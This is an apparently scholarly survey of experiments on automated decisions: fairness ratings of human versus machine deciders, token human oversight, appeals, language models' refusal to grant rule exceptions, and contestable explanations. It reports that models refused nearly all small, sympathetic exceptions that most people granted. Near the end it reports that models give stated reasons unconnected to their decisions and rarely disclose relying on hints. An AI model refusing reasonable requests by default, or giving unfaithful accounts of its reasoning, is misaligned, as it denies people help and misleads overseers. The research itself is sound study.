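| Empty reference to rules | "based on the applicable regulations" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Abstract rule | "The prerequisite is a relevant degree" | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Counterfactual | "If you had earned 10 credit points" | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
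| Causal | "you did not earn the required number of credit points" | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |

Reasons about the individual case raised the ratings of both deciders, but they raised the machine's more, closing about two-thirds of the gap between them. In this experiment, a machine that gave such reasons scored more than half a point higher than a human who gave none.

The gap closed more in some settings than in others. With individual reasons, it almost vanished in the university case (0.06 to 0.08 points) and was about 0.2 in the asylum case, small enough to be chance. In the daycare case, a gap of 0.26 to 0.36 remained. Causal and counterfactual reasons did about equally well overall, but causal reasons did better in the daycare case. The counterfactual letter there told a mother who wanted a place near home that she could have had one further away, which participants may have found unhelpful.

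The empty reference to "applicable regulations" also raised ratings, although readers would already assume that regulations applied. It raised ratings for the human at least as much as for the machine, so it didn't narrow the gap. In the university letters, participants rated the empty reference about as fair as a full account of the missing credit points when Meyer had signed, but rated the full account clearly higher when the letter was automated.

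The asylum seeker's request comes closest to a plea for an exception. The rule for family reunification counted only spouses and minor children, so his sister didn't qualify him. The more specific letters included this explanation, but none discussed whether living near a sister might matter just as much. Individual reasons raised ratings less in his case than in the other two. Perhaps some participants understood the rule and disagreed with it, as the one-dollar applicant does, but the three cases differ in too many ways to be sure. Henning and Langenbach note that the decisions in their study depended on clear factors, and that reasons might work differently where an official has discretion.

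### A human who barely looks

Agencies seldom choose between a person working alone and a machine working alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans about four procedures for predicting crime, admitting pupils to schools and placing refugees. Participants judged the procedures without learning how any case came out. Their average ratings, again from 1 to 7, were:

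- 5.20 for a human who has an algorithm's assessment and always makes one of her own too
- 4.89 for a human without an algorithm
- 4.84 for a human who usually relies on the algorithm and only sometimes checks
- 4.64 for an algorithm that nobody can override

Participants liked a careful human who used a tool best. But they rated a human who mostly followed the algorithm about the same as one who did all the work herself.

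Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also found that beliefs about accuracy didn't explain why the algorithm working alone scored low, since participants thought it about as accurate as the unaided human and still rated it less fair. This conflicts with the explanation that Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia favour. The studies used different cases and recruited people differently, and John's story always ended badly for him, so it's hard to say which result would hold more generally. For now, there is little evidence for the prediction that better machines will close the gap.

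A larger study suggests that people's tolerance for light human checking is robust. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration with 7,651 participants. The fairness gap between human and AI judges disappeared when a human judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even when the review was minimal. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), an experiment with 264 participants, also found that people rated joint decisions by a human and an AI similarly to human decisions.

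Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn that this encourages "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. A Nevada referee who signs a draft ruling after five minutes would probably satisfy most of their participants. European regulators seem to set a higher standard than the public does, since they don't count token review as human involvement.

Minimal review closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an earlier experiment by Miller and Keiser that fits this pattern. Black participants who saw a picture suggesting that few of the local police were Black preferred red-light cameras to an officer. People's desire for human involvement presumably depends on who they expect that human to be.

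One experiment found no benefit from human oversight. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people about a bank that had refused a loan to a fictional customer. They varied whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee stepped in when the algorithm was unsure, and whether the customer could contest the result. Explanations improved ratings of the information the customer received, and a chance to contest improved ratings of the procedure. The employee's involvement had no detectable effect on ratings of the procedure, though it may have made the procedure seem slightly less consistent and more biased.

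The employee's role may explain the discrepancy. The judges in the 2026 experiments made the final decision, but the employee looked only at cases that were difficult for the algorithm, so participants couldn't assume that she had looked at Kim's. The sample was also small, with only about eleven people reading each of the 24 versions of the story.

### What an appeal is worth to people

Yurrita and colleagues offered some participants one of two kinds of appeal. In one, Kim could object and add information, and the same system would reassess the application. In the other, a different human would make a new decision from the original information. Both appeals raised the fairness ratings, and the researchers couldn't detect a difference between them. This is the most direct comparison in this section between offering new reasons and getting a human, but the sample was so small that the study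 could easily have missed a real difference.

Participants did not think Kim had much of a say with either appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice at −1.84 without an appeal and −0.81 with the chance to object and add information.

Wang and colleagues came closer to people with something at stake, by recruiting 1,919 Americans who were looking for work. Each made eight choices between two imaginary AI hiring systems, whose features the researchers combined at random. They could then estimate how much each feature raised the chance that a job seeker would choose a system:

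| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| A human decides, with AI suggestions or after AI screening | 27 percentage points |
| Human review after a rejection | 16 |
| A human evaluation on request from the start | 13 |
| A meaningful explanation | 13 |
| An independent audit for bias | 7 |
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected instead of 30% | 29 |

Job seekers thus valued a human decider about as much as a two-thirds cut in wrongful rejections. This makes it harder, at least for now, to accept Huq's suggestion that the wish for a human is merely an aesthetic preference.

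The experiment also tested why people want appeals. Job seekers placed nearly the same value on an appeal whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher error rate. Appeals that reversed half of the wrongful rejections, for example, would help 15 of every 100 qualified applicants at the higher rate and 5 at the lower one. Wang and colleagues take this result as consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake.

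There are less flattering explanations. Job seekers may have assumed that an employer with a bad system would run bad appeals too, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. They may also have judged each feature separately, without working out how one affected another. Another result from the same experiment supports this last explanation. In one version of human involvement, the AI screened out some applicants before any human saw them. That does little to help a qualified person whom the AI wrongly rejects, but job seekers liked it only 3 percentage points less than a version in which the AI just made suggestions. This gap didn't grow with the error rate either.

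A human handled both the appeal and the evaluation on request, so these results can't show how much people would value an appeal to a machine. Wang and colleagues cite one relevant finding by Lyons and colleagues, that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

### Imagined refusals

The refusals in all of these experiments were imaginary, and most participants were judging what happened to somebody else. Wang's job seekers could picture themselves in the situation, but their choices had no consequences for them, and they couldn't turn down both systems. None of the experiments followed people who had appealed a real automated decision. Such people might care much more about winning, or about an insult that someone reading about an imaginary case wouldn't feel.

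Ratings are also an uncertain guide to behaviour. On a five-point scale, the job seekers in Wang's study rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. People who need work may put up with a procedure they think illegitimate, so an employer that receives many applications can't infer that applicants accept how it hires.

Most of the machines in these experiments were also hypothetical. Participants read that "an algorithm" or "AI" had decided, and none of them submitted a case to a language model and read its answer. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's participants had to trust that the algorithm considered what John said. A claimant who writes to a language model can check whether the reply addresses her point about the hospital stay. A good reply might narrow the gap more than a described hearing did, but a fluent reply that missed her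 point might widen it.

Attitudes could also change as people get used to such systems. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia collected their data before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Wang's job seekers, who took part in 2026, still put a human decider ahead of every other procedural feature, so a few years of everyday chatbots haven't removed the preference. The questions in the two studies differ too much to show whether it is shrinking. The preference also isn't universal. In a survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe, students rated university admissions by an algorithm as fairer and less biased than admissions by a committee.

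### From a preference to a right

Even a common preference supports a right only if it reflects an interest that holds up on examination. If most applicants preferred older officials, nobody would think they were entitled to one. It therefore matters why people prefer humans to make decisions.

Some people may prefer human decision-makers because they expect them to make fewer mistakes. That argument depends on whether they are right, and the bail judges' record of overrides gives some reason to doubt it. Others want somebody to hear and answer them. The experiments suggest that a machine can partly meet that wish, and that much of this comes from giving individual reasons, which an agency could add to every letter. This counts against a right to a human decision under Vredenburgh's test, which is whether a right protects people's interest better than the alternatives would.

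A third group may simply object to a machine judging them. Surveys can show how common this objection is, but not whether it is justified. Pasquale's argument that somebody should think about the claimant would be no stronger or weaker if every participant had preferred the machine.

Governments have a separate reason to care about the ratings. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite research finding that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair, so people may be more likely to disobey a court they distrust. But this interest belongs to the state, which could serve it with a human, a better letter or a token signature, whichever costs least. It doesn't entitle an individual claimant to anything, and it would disappear if people stopped minding decisions made by machines.

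Relying on ratings also rewards persuasive letters whether or not they give the real reasons for a decision. Henning and Langenbach's participants could judge only the text, so the letter about the graduate's credit points would have scored the same if the university's program had rejected her for some other reason. By checking her certificate, she could have caught a false reason, but not one that was true of her and had played no part in the decision. If she had then earned the two missing credit points, the program would have rejected her again.

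## Experiments on whether language models make exceptions

Some studies have given real language models a rule and a request for an exception, then compared the models' answers with people's. These studies test how a model responds to a plea like the one-dollar applicant's, whereas the fairness experiments mostly described imaginary machines.

### One dollar over

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested a case very close to the one-dollar case. They asked people to imagine being a welfare counsellor who gives out food stamps. A family can have them today if its gross monthly income is $150 or less, and may otherwise wait up to 45 days. The family applying earns $151. Of the people who read this version, 79.1 per cent gave the family food stamps that day.

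The study had ten scenarios with six versions each. Some scenarios varied the size of the breach. In one, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and won't pay more than $10, but the cheapest bag costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version. Other scenarios varied the reason. In one, an airline customer with an unchangeable ticket wants to fly home early to say goodbye to their father, who is going on holiday in one version and entering a hospice in another. Each of 303 Americans answered one version of every scenario, so about fifty people saw each version. A 2026 revision of the study tested thirteen models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic on the same questions.

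People usually became more willing to bend a rule as the case for doing so got stronger. 9.4 per cent would deliver a pizza 15 miles beyond the shop's delivery area, while 59.6 per cent would deliver one 0.01 miles beyond it.

The five OpenAI and Meta models in the original study refused close to 100 per cent of the time in nearly every version. The paper plots the rates for the food stamp scenario without stating them, but at every income level all five models refused significantly more often than people. GPT-4o refused to buy the flour at $10.01 because that exceeded the friend's budget. A participant who bought it explained, "It's the spirit of the request, not the letter". Google's models were somewhat more flexible than OpenAI's, but still much stricter than people.

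The models were not clearly wrong about the food stamps. Nothing in the scenario allows the counsellor to waive the limit, so a real clerk in that position would break the rules by helping the family. The friend who wanted flour can forgive an extra cent afterwards, but a clerk can't ask the legislature to forgive an exception. The participants also risked nothing by being generous. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that trained professionals might stick closer to policy, and that strictness is sometimes the better choice.

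People made exceptions inconsistently too. The researchers had expected approval to rise steadily as a family's income approached the limit, but participants refused a family on $201 more often than one on $226. With about fifty answers per version, that difference may be due to chance. Even at $151, where most people agreed, two identical families judged by two randomly chosen participants would get different answers about a third of the time (2 × 0.791 × 0.209 = 0.33), whereas a model that always refuses would at least treat them alike.

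### What changes the answer

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tried three ways of making the models decide more like people. They told GPT-4o to judge by consequences, by duty or by good character, which changed its explanations but seldom its decisions. It still refused significantly more often than people in 175 of 180 combinations of framework and version. When told to judge by consequences, it explained that the friend might be upset about the extra cent. When told to judge by good character, it justified turning down the flour as a matter of integrity. Since its decisions seldom changed with its stated reasons, those reasons probably didn't produce the decisions.

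Step-by-step reasoning helped slightly. For GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the average gap between the model's refusal rate and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. Because this model refused nearly everything, the original gap implies that people granted about 45 per cent of all requests. A model that granted every request would therefore have had a larger gap than one that refused them all.

Extra training on human answers had a much larger effect. The table shows the average gap, again in percentage points, for two models.

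| Extra training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| 303 yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 (50 answers) | 21.9 (303 answers) |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

The fifty explained answers that changed GPT-4o so much averaged about eighteen words each, or roughly 900 words per scenario. The original paper concluded that models need to learn how people decide and not just what they decide. The Gemini results in the revision weaken that conclusion, because plain yes-or-no answers worked at least as well for Gemini. OpenAI's platform rejected the training data for several scenarios, including the one about food stamps, so the GPT-4o figures in the second and third rows cover only four or five scenarios.

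The trained models learned something about which requests people find stronger, rather than only becoming more lenient, and this carried over to scenarios outside their training. When the researchers shuffled the six versions of each scenario and recalculated the gap, the models matched people far less closely than they did with the versions in their true order.

That suggests the models are strict largely by default, at least for such small, sympathetic breaches. But the scenarios present every fact as true, so they don't test Huq's worry about applicants who make up a story. Training also shifts power to whoever supplies the examples. If an agency used these fifty answers, fifty members of the public would be setting its policy on exceptions, and the legislature that wrote the income limit might object.

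### The guide dog and the parrot

In 2022 it was reasonable to suspect that a language model might refuse exceptions because it couldn't tell what a rule was for. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, collected 148 cases about jumping queues, damaging a neighbour's property and "cannonballing" into a swimming pool at a summer camp. Of the people they surveyed, 88 per cent would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar go to the front of a queue, and 5 per cent would let someone whose flight leaves in three hours do the same.

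The models of the time had to predict what most people would say, and most did little better than guessing. Some almost always predicted that people would allow the breach, while others almost never did. Nearly all of the mistakes made by InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were predictions that people would stick to the rule. It did worse than chance when asked about the purpose behind a rule. Asking it a series of questions about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose improved its predictions, but the predictions were still poor.

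Newer models do much better at this. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, ran five experiments on thirteen models, using examples much like Schauer's dog sign. In one example, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets disturbing its customers. One customer brings a well-behaved service dog, which breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose. Another brings a squawking parrot, which defeats the rule's purpose without breaking its wording. People and models rated their agreement that each customer broke the rule.

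Both the wording and the purpose affected every model's ratings, as they did people's. The researchers wrote some of the cases after the first four models' training ended, so those models couldn't have memorised the answers to those cases. For a second group of models, the correlation with people's ratings was typically about 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match.

This doesn't contradict the food stamp results, because recognising a rule's purpose is different from acting on it. The wording influenced the second group's ratings about twice as much as the purpose did. In another of the experiments, Claude 3 Opus answered at least 89 per cent of the time that somebody who had violated only the wording had broken the rule. Nunes and colleagues also asked whether the person broke the rule, not whether to overlook the breach, and somebody can think that the dog's owner broke the rule and still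 offer her a table.

A model may therefore refuse the one-dollar applicant without having misunderstood her. It may have identified the purpose of the limit but given that purpose too little weight, or it may have treated the limit as an instruction to follow regardless of purpose.

### A war criminal and 31 judges

Members of the public are a lenient standard for judging models that a benefits office might use. Two other experiments compare models with US federal judges.

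Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal by a general convicted of helping to commit war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The case was real, but the researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the judges received a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and the other half one that favoured overturning it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

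The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rate at which they upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and questions of law and policy but never the defendant's character. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024), a follow-up with 91 students at elite law schools, found that the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

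In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to GPT-4o, running each of the four versions 25 times. GPT-4o decided much as the students had. When the precedent favoured upholding the conviction, it did so in all 25 runs for the sympathetic defendant and in 24 of 25 for the unsympathetic one. The judges upheld the conviction every time for the unsympathetic defendant, but only 40 per cent of the time for the sympathetic one. Posner and Saran tried changing GPT-4o's instructions to make it decide more like a judge, but this did not work.

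The comparison has weaknesses. There were only about eight judges for each version. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so a judge who departed from it wasn't necessarily making a mistake. GPT-4o also worked from summaries, because the trial judgment alone ran to about 164,000 words, more than it could take in at once. And a hundred runs of one model show how consistent that model is, not how a hundred independent judges would vote.

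### A car crash and 61 judges

The other experiment used a more ordinary case. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, asked 61 federal judges which state's law applied to a car accident. A passenger had suffered severe injuries while her friend was driving, and an earlier judge had assessed her damages for pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would get the full amount under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

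Half the judges sat in an imaginary Wyoming court, which was bound by a rule to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others sat in South Dakota, where courts follow a standard and choose whichever state has the "most significant relationship" with the dispute. The researchers took this to mean the state where both friends lived. The accident was always in one of the two states and the friends' home in the other, so the two courts should have reached opposite results on the same facts. The researchers also varied whether the passenger or the driver was more sympathetic.

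The judges reached the legally correct result 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the same papers 200 times, and it was correct every time. So was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The table shows how often the judges were correct in each situation, calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

| Court | What the law required | Sympathetic driver | Sympathetic passenger |
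|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Cap | 100% | 33% |
| Wyoming (rule) | No cap | 75% | 100% |
| South Dakota (standard) | Cap | 33% | 18% |
| South Dakota (standard) | No cap | 75% | 54% |

Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy affected judges' choice of law. Judges chose the uncapped law about 22 percentage points more often for a sympathetic passenger, but there were so few judges that the difference could easily be due to chance.

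A clearer pattern is that the judges avoided the cap, applying it in 31 per cent of their cases when the law called for it in 46 per cent. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges were trying to do justice. The judges had read a gruesome description of the passenger's injuries, and a cap would have cut her compensation by two-thirds. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, so courts have openly defended the judges' apparent objection.

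If that is the explanation, some of the judges' supposed errors were exceptions. Those in South Dakota may not even have departed from the law, because a standard such as "most significant relationship" leaves room for judgment, and Posner and Saran doubt that it always points to the friends' home state. Wyoming's rule leaves no such room, yet two-thirds of the judges whose case involved a sympathetic passenger refused to apply a cap that the rule plainly required.

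The explanation doesn't account for every result, though. In South Dakota, nearly half of the judges with a sympathetic passenger imposed the cap on her, which was unlawful on the researchers' reading and also unkind to her.

### Law or justice on request

These experiments asked the models to apply a rule, so strictness may be a sensible response. Katz and Zamir (2026) used a different request in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. In six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and legal professionals, including judges. In each case, a legal rule conflicted with justice in the particular situation.

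When the researchers told the models to decide by either law or justice, the models largely ignored the other, while people gave some weight to both. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. The models became somewhat less rigid when told to consider sympathy for the people in the case, or to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding themselves, but they remained far more rigid than people.

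Katz and Zamir's models could act like an official at either end of Schauer's continuum when instructed to. The official in between, who gives a rule weight but lets strong reasons defeat it, is the hardest for them to imitate, and that is the kind an agency would most often want. For example, an agency that lets officials waive an income limit for hardship wants them to use the waiver, but not to give a voucher to every applicant who describes a hardship.

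Katz and Zamir tested models on instructions alone, while DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found that examples had much more effect than instructions. A model trained on a few hundred real waiver decisions might learn the balance that it doesn't learn from a sentence in its instructions. This is a guess, because none of these studies trained a model on officials' decisions under a legal rule.

### Mercy or bias

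Training a model to be as flexible as people is a good idea only if people are flexible for good reasons, which is hard to establish in the war crimes case. A judge who was lenient to the regretful general may have been showing mercy to somebody who had changed. But the two defendants differed in nationality as well as remorse, so the judge may have been harder on a Serb than on a Croat. Posner and Saran also mention that a judge could take remorse as a sign that the general had never intended the crimes, which would make it legally relevant. The written reasons can't settle which explanation is right, because they don't mention the defendant's character.

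People who gave out food stamps or bought flour had no reason to hide their motives. The family at $152 could cite their explanation and ask for the same treatment. When an official is lenient for a reason she won't write down, nobody can challenge that reason or rely on it in another case. Her silence may hide bias, but a judge who thinks the law is too harsh may also prefer not to say so, and an applicant can't tell which is true.

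Unwritten reasons also limit what a model can learn. Posner and Saran decided against training GPT-4o on published opinions, partly because opinions that never mention sympathy are unlikely to teach a model to consider it. A model trained on those opinions would learn only the reasons judges put in writing, so it would lack their mercy but might also be free of their prejudices.

The models also vary less than people do. In a study of criminal sentencing, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. Judges who disagree about the same file all have the same facts about the defendant, so defenders of individual justice can't use their disagreement as support. But distance from the average is a poor way to judge whether an exception is just. If one judge notices something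 important that the others miss, her sentence will be further from the average than theirs.

Posner would have humans decide close cases. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he wanted "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". He also observed that law students apply the law as rigidly as the models do, and asked whether anyone would want the students as judges. But it is hard to argue about a reason that nobody has disclosed, and Cox's rational judge would leave the coin flip out of his opinion, just as the judges in the war crimes case left out whatever influenced them.

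### Newer models

None of these experiments tested the models in use at the end of 2026 on whether to grant an exception. The newest models in the revised food stamp study and in Katz and Zamir's experiments date from 2025. Nunes and colleagues tested models released up to early July 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but asked them only whether somebody had broken a rule.

The older results may not hold for newer models, and more capable models aren't necessarily more flexible. In the car crash case, GPT-4o tended to avoid the damages cap, as the judges did, while the newer GPT-5 applied it whenever the law called for it. Claude Sonnet 5, however, relied slightly less on a rule's wording when Nunes and colleagues let it reason for longer, although most of the models they tested this way showed no such change.

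An agency that wanted a model to handle hardship waivers would therefore have to test that model itself. It would need to state the waiver in the instructions, include weak and false excuses among the good ones, and compare the model's answers with those of its own officials rather than those of people recruited online, who don't have to stay within a budget.

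## Tests of explanations and appeals without a human decider

An agency can test a model on thousands of cases before using it, but a refused applicant knows only her own case and what the decider tells her about it. How she can object depends partly on the kind of explanation she receives.

### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose the borrower who missed three payments while she was in hospital applies for a loan from her bank, which refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 21 per cent. The bank's model, invented for this example, starts at 10 per cent, adds 4 percentage points for each missed payment and 0.5 for each $1,000 of debt, and subtracts 0.2 for each $1,000 of income. She owes $12,000 and earns $40,000. The bank's records wrongly show four missed payments, so her estimated risk is 10 + 16 + 6 − 8 = 24 per cent, and the bank refuses her. With the correct number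 of missed payments, her estimated risk would be 20 per cent and she would get the loan.

The bank could explain the refusal in four ways:

- a trace of the rules applied: "Applicant is an adult: yes. Risk is 21 per cent or less: no. Refuse."
- a list of weighted factors: "Missed payments +16, debts +6, income −8."
- a counterfactual explanation: "With an income of $55,000, you would have qualified."
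- a statement written by a language model: "Your repayment history suggests that you might struggle with further debt."

All four are accurate descriptions of what the bank did, but they help her with different objections.

| Explanation | Wrong fact | Wrong weight | Wrong rule | Deserves an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | Hidden, unless it prints her record | Hidden inside the risk estimate | Shows the 21 per cent limit | Shows whether the program has a step for waivers |
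| Weighted factors | Shown if the list includes her own figures | Shown | Shows what counts, but not the limit | Hidden |
| Counterfactual | Shown only if it changes the wrong entry | Mostly hidden | Hints at the limit | Hidden |
| Language model's statement | Depends on what it mentions | Usually vague | Depends on what it mentions | May mention a waiver, or invent one |

The counterfactual about income is true and easy to understand, but it would lead her to look for a better-paid job when the bank has miscounted her missed payments. "If you had missed three payments instead of four" would be equally true and would show her the mistake at once. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call this the Rashomon problem. Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and the bank chooses which one to send, so it may choose one that hides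 its mistakes.

They also point out that people need different counterfactuals for different purposes. An applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know what she can change, such as her debts, while one who suspects discrimination needs to know whether the decision would have changed if she had been younger or of another race. A bank that automatically sends applicants the most achievable change will therefore tend to leave out evidence of discrimination.

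For clerical errors, Huang and Grote recommend showing people the record and asking whether it is right, which is simpler than any of the four explanations. The borrower would notice the fourth missed payment without knowing anything about the model.

A list of weights helps her less if it describes applicants in general. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) mentions an Amsterdam appeal court ruling that only aggregate weights have to be disclosed. With a model as simple as this bank's, she could work out her own score from those weights. In a more complex model, a missed payment might count heavily for one applicant and barely at all for another, so she couldn't tell from the average how much it counted in her case.

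### What an explanation can prove

Something odd in an explanation does not prove that the decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines how far three common explanation methods can help someone who wants a decision reversed.

Three methods of explaining an automated decision are counterfactual explanations, LIME and Anchors. LIME runs a complex model on many slightly altered versions of an application and fits a simple weighted list of factors to the results. Anchors looks for a few facts that almost settle the decision for similar applicants, such as "four missed payments and more than $10,000 of debt".

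Suppose LIME indicates that the borrower would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. That seems backwards, and the model may well have learned something false. But Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if her intuition is correct, such a conflict establishes only that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near her case. They could be wrong for people who ask for slightly more and still be right for her. Counterfactuals and Anchors can provide stronger evidence by showing that the model makes a wrong decision about somebody similar, but they can't show that it made one about her. Since most models make mistakes somewhere, the bank could reasonably dismiss this evidence.

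The intuition that nearly identical people should be treated the same is sometimes wrong too. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may be nearly identical, but a lender has a legal reason to treat them differently.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that, by the decider's own standards, three other kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is an error in the record that changes the result when corrected, such as the borrower's miscounted payment.

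Their second kind is disagreement between models that are about equally accurate overall. Developers make arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers that a model starts from, and these choices can change the result for particular people. Say the bank trains 100 such models, and 65 refuse the borrower while 35 accept her. Whichever answer is right, at least 35 of the models are wrong, so there is at least a 35 per cent chance that a model picked at random gives her the wrong answer.

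This seems a better reason to review the refusal than to reverse it. If refusing her is correct, the bank's model is one of the 65 that got it right, and the 35 per cent is not evidence against it. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence good enough to trigger a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision. Most of what explanations reveal would be good enough only to trigger a review.

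The third kind is a relevant fact that the model never considered, like the hospital stay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that giving an ideal predictor more facts never increases the mistakes it makes on average. This formalizes the argument for telling the sociologist about the broken leg. But the proof assumes that the new facts are true, and real banks have no ideal predictor for hospital stays, so the borrower has to persuade somebody that her stay changes her risk enough to matter.

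She may also not realise that it matters. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to suffer chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets are often low in iron, and too little iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the model's pattern doesn't fit him. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" lets him object only if he knows how iron is linked to fatigue and to his disease.

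None of this evidence helps the one-dollar applicant, because the agency made no mistake about her. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately hold deciders to their own standards and leave it to others to object to those standards.

### Running the decision again

If the problem with explanations is that the decider chooses them, applicants could be allowed to ask their own questions. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes that people who receive a harmful decision should have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. They could change their details, rerun the decision and see the new score, up to 50 times. The organisation would have to use the same version of the model that made the decision, but wouldn't have to reveal how the model works.

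In Stewart's example, a hiring program gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. Changing her name instead raises it to 0.58, which is still too low. She could appeal based on the first result because it crosses the threshold. Stewart would also allow an appeal based on a change of more than 15 percentile points, a smaller change close to the threshold, or at least three results that fit a known pattern of discrimination. The employer would then have to justify the difference. It might say that the later date implies more recent training, and an independent adjudicator would have to decide whether that was a good reason.

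The hospitalised borrower could enter three missed payments, see the risk fall to 20 per cent and send the result to the bank with her statements. She couldn't test the effect of her hospital stay, because the program has no field for it.

Rerunning might be most useful when a language model reads people's letters. If the one-dollar applicant wrote to such a model, she could delete the paragraph about her rent and see whether the answer changed. She could also replace it with a much stronger plea, such as that she faces eviction tomorrow. If the model refused every version, she would have good evidence that it wasn't giving hardship any weight. A language model can answer the same letter differently each time, so she would need to submit each version several times. Fifty runs would allow ten tries at each of five versions.

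Fifty runs cover fewer features than they seem to. Huang and Grote give the example of a model that would still reject a candidate if only her race or only her sex were different, but would accept her if both were. To rule out such cases, she has to test every combination of the features she suspects. Five features have 31 combinations, which fit within Stewart's limit, but six have 63.

Huang and Grote favour a similar scheme, with caseworkers to help people choose their questions. They compare an applicant to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows more about her own life than any doctor but doesn't know which part to mention. Limits on the number of runs protect privacy, because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. Access also helps people tailor their applications to the model, and Huang and Grote note that those who are already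 well off are usually best able to do this.

Organisations could also cheat by making the test version of a system behave well while the real one continued to discriminate, much as some carmakers programmed engines to run cleanly only during emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced audits, and penalties for organisations that treat tests differently from real applications.

Stewart supports the proposal with a survey of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Challengers who obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved won 101 of their 109 finished cases, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. How well the organisation had explained itself made no visible difference. Among challengers with evidence, 94 per cent won whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no other evidence lost.

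These figures support the proposal less than they appear to. Lawyers seldom bring cases they can't prove, and a strong case may be what persuades a judge to order disclosure. Stewart acknowledges this, and also classified every case alone. "Evidence" in the survey mostly meant documents and output patterns that lawyers obtained, so the survey doesn't test whether an ordinary applicant with 50 runs and no lawyer would do any better.

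### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A bank can check a counterfactual about its own model by running the model on the changed inputs. A language model's written reasons are harder to check, because it can produce a sensible paragraph for almost any decision. Researchers have tested both the explanations that models give for their answers and the "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out while working towards an answer.

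An early test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark suggesting which answer is correct. If the model changes its answer to match, a faithful account would mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises a 2025 result in which reasoning models disclosed relying on the hint less than 20 per cent of the time. But models can copy a hint with almost no written reasoning, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research finding that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer.

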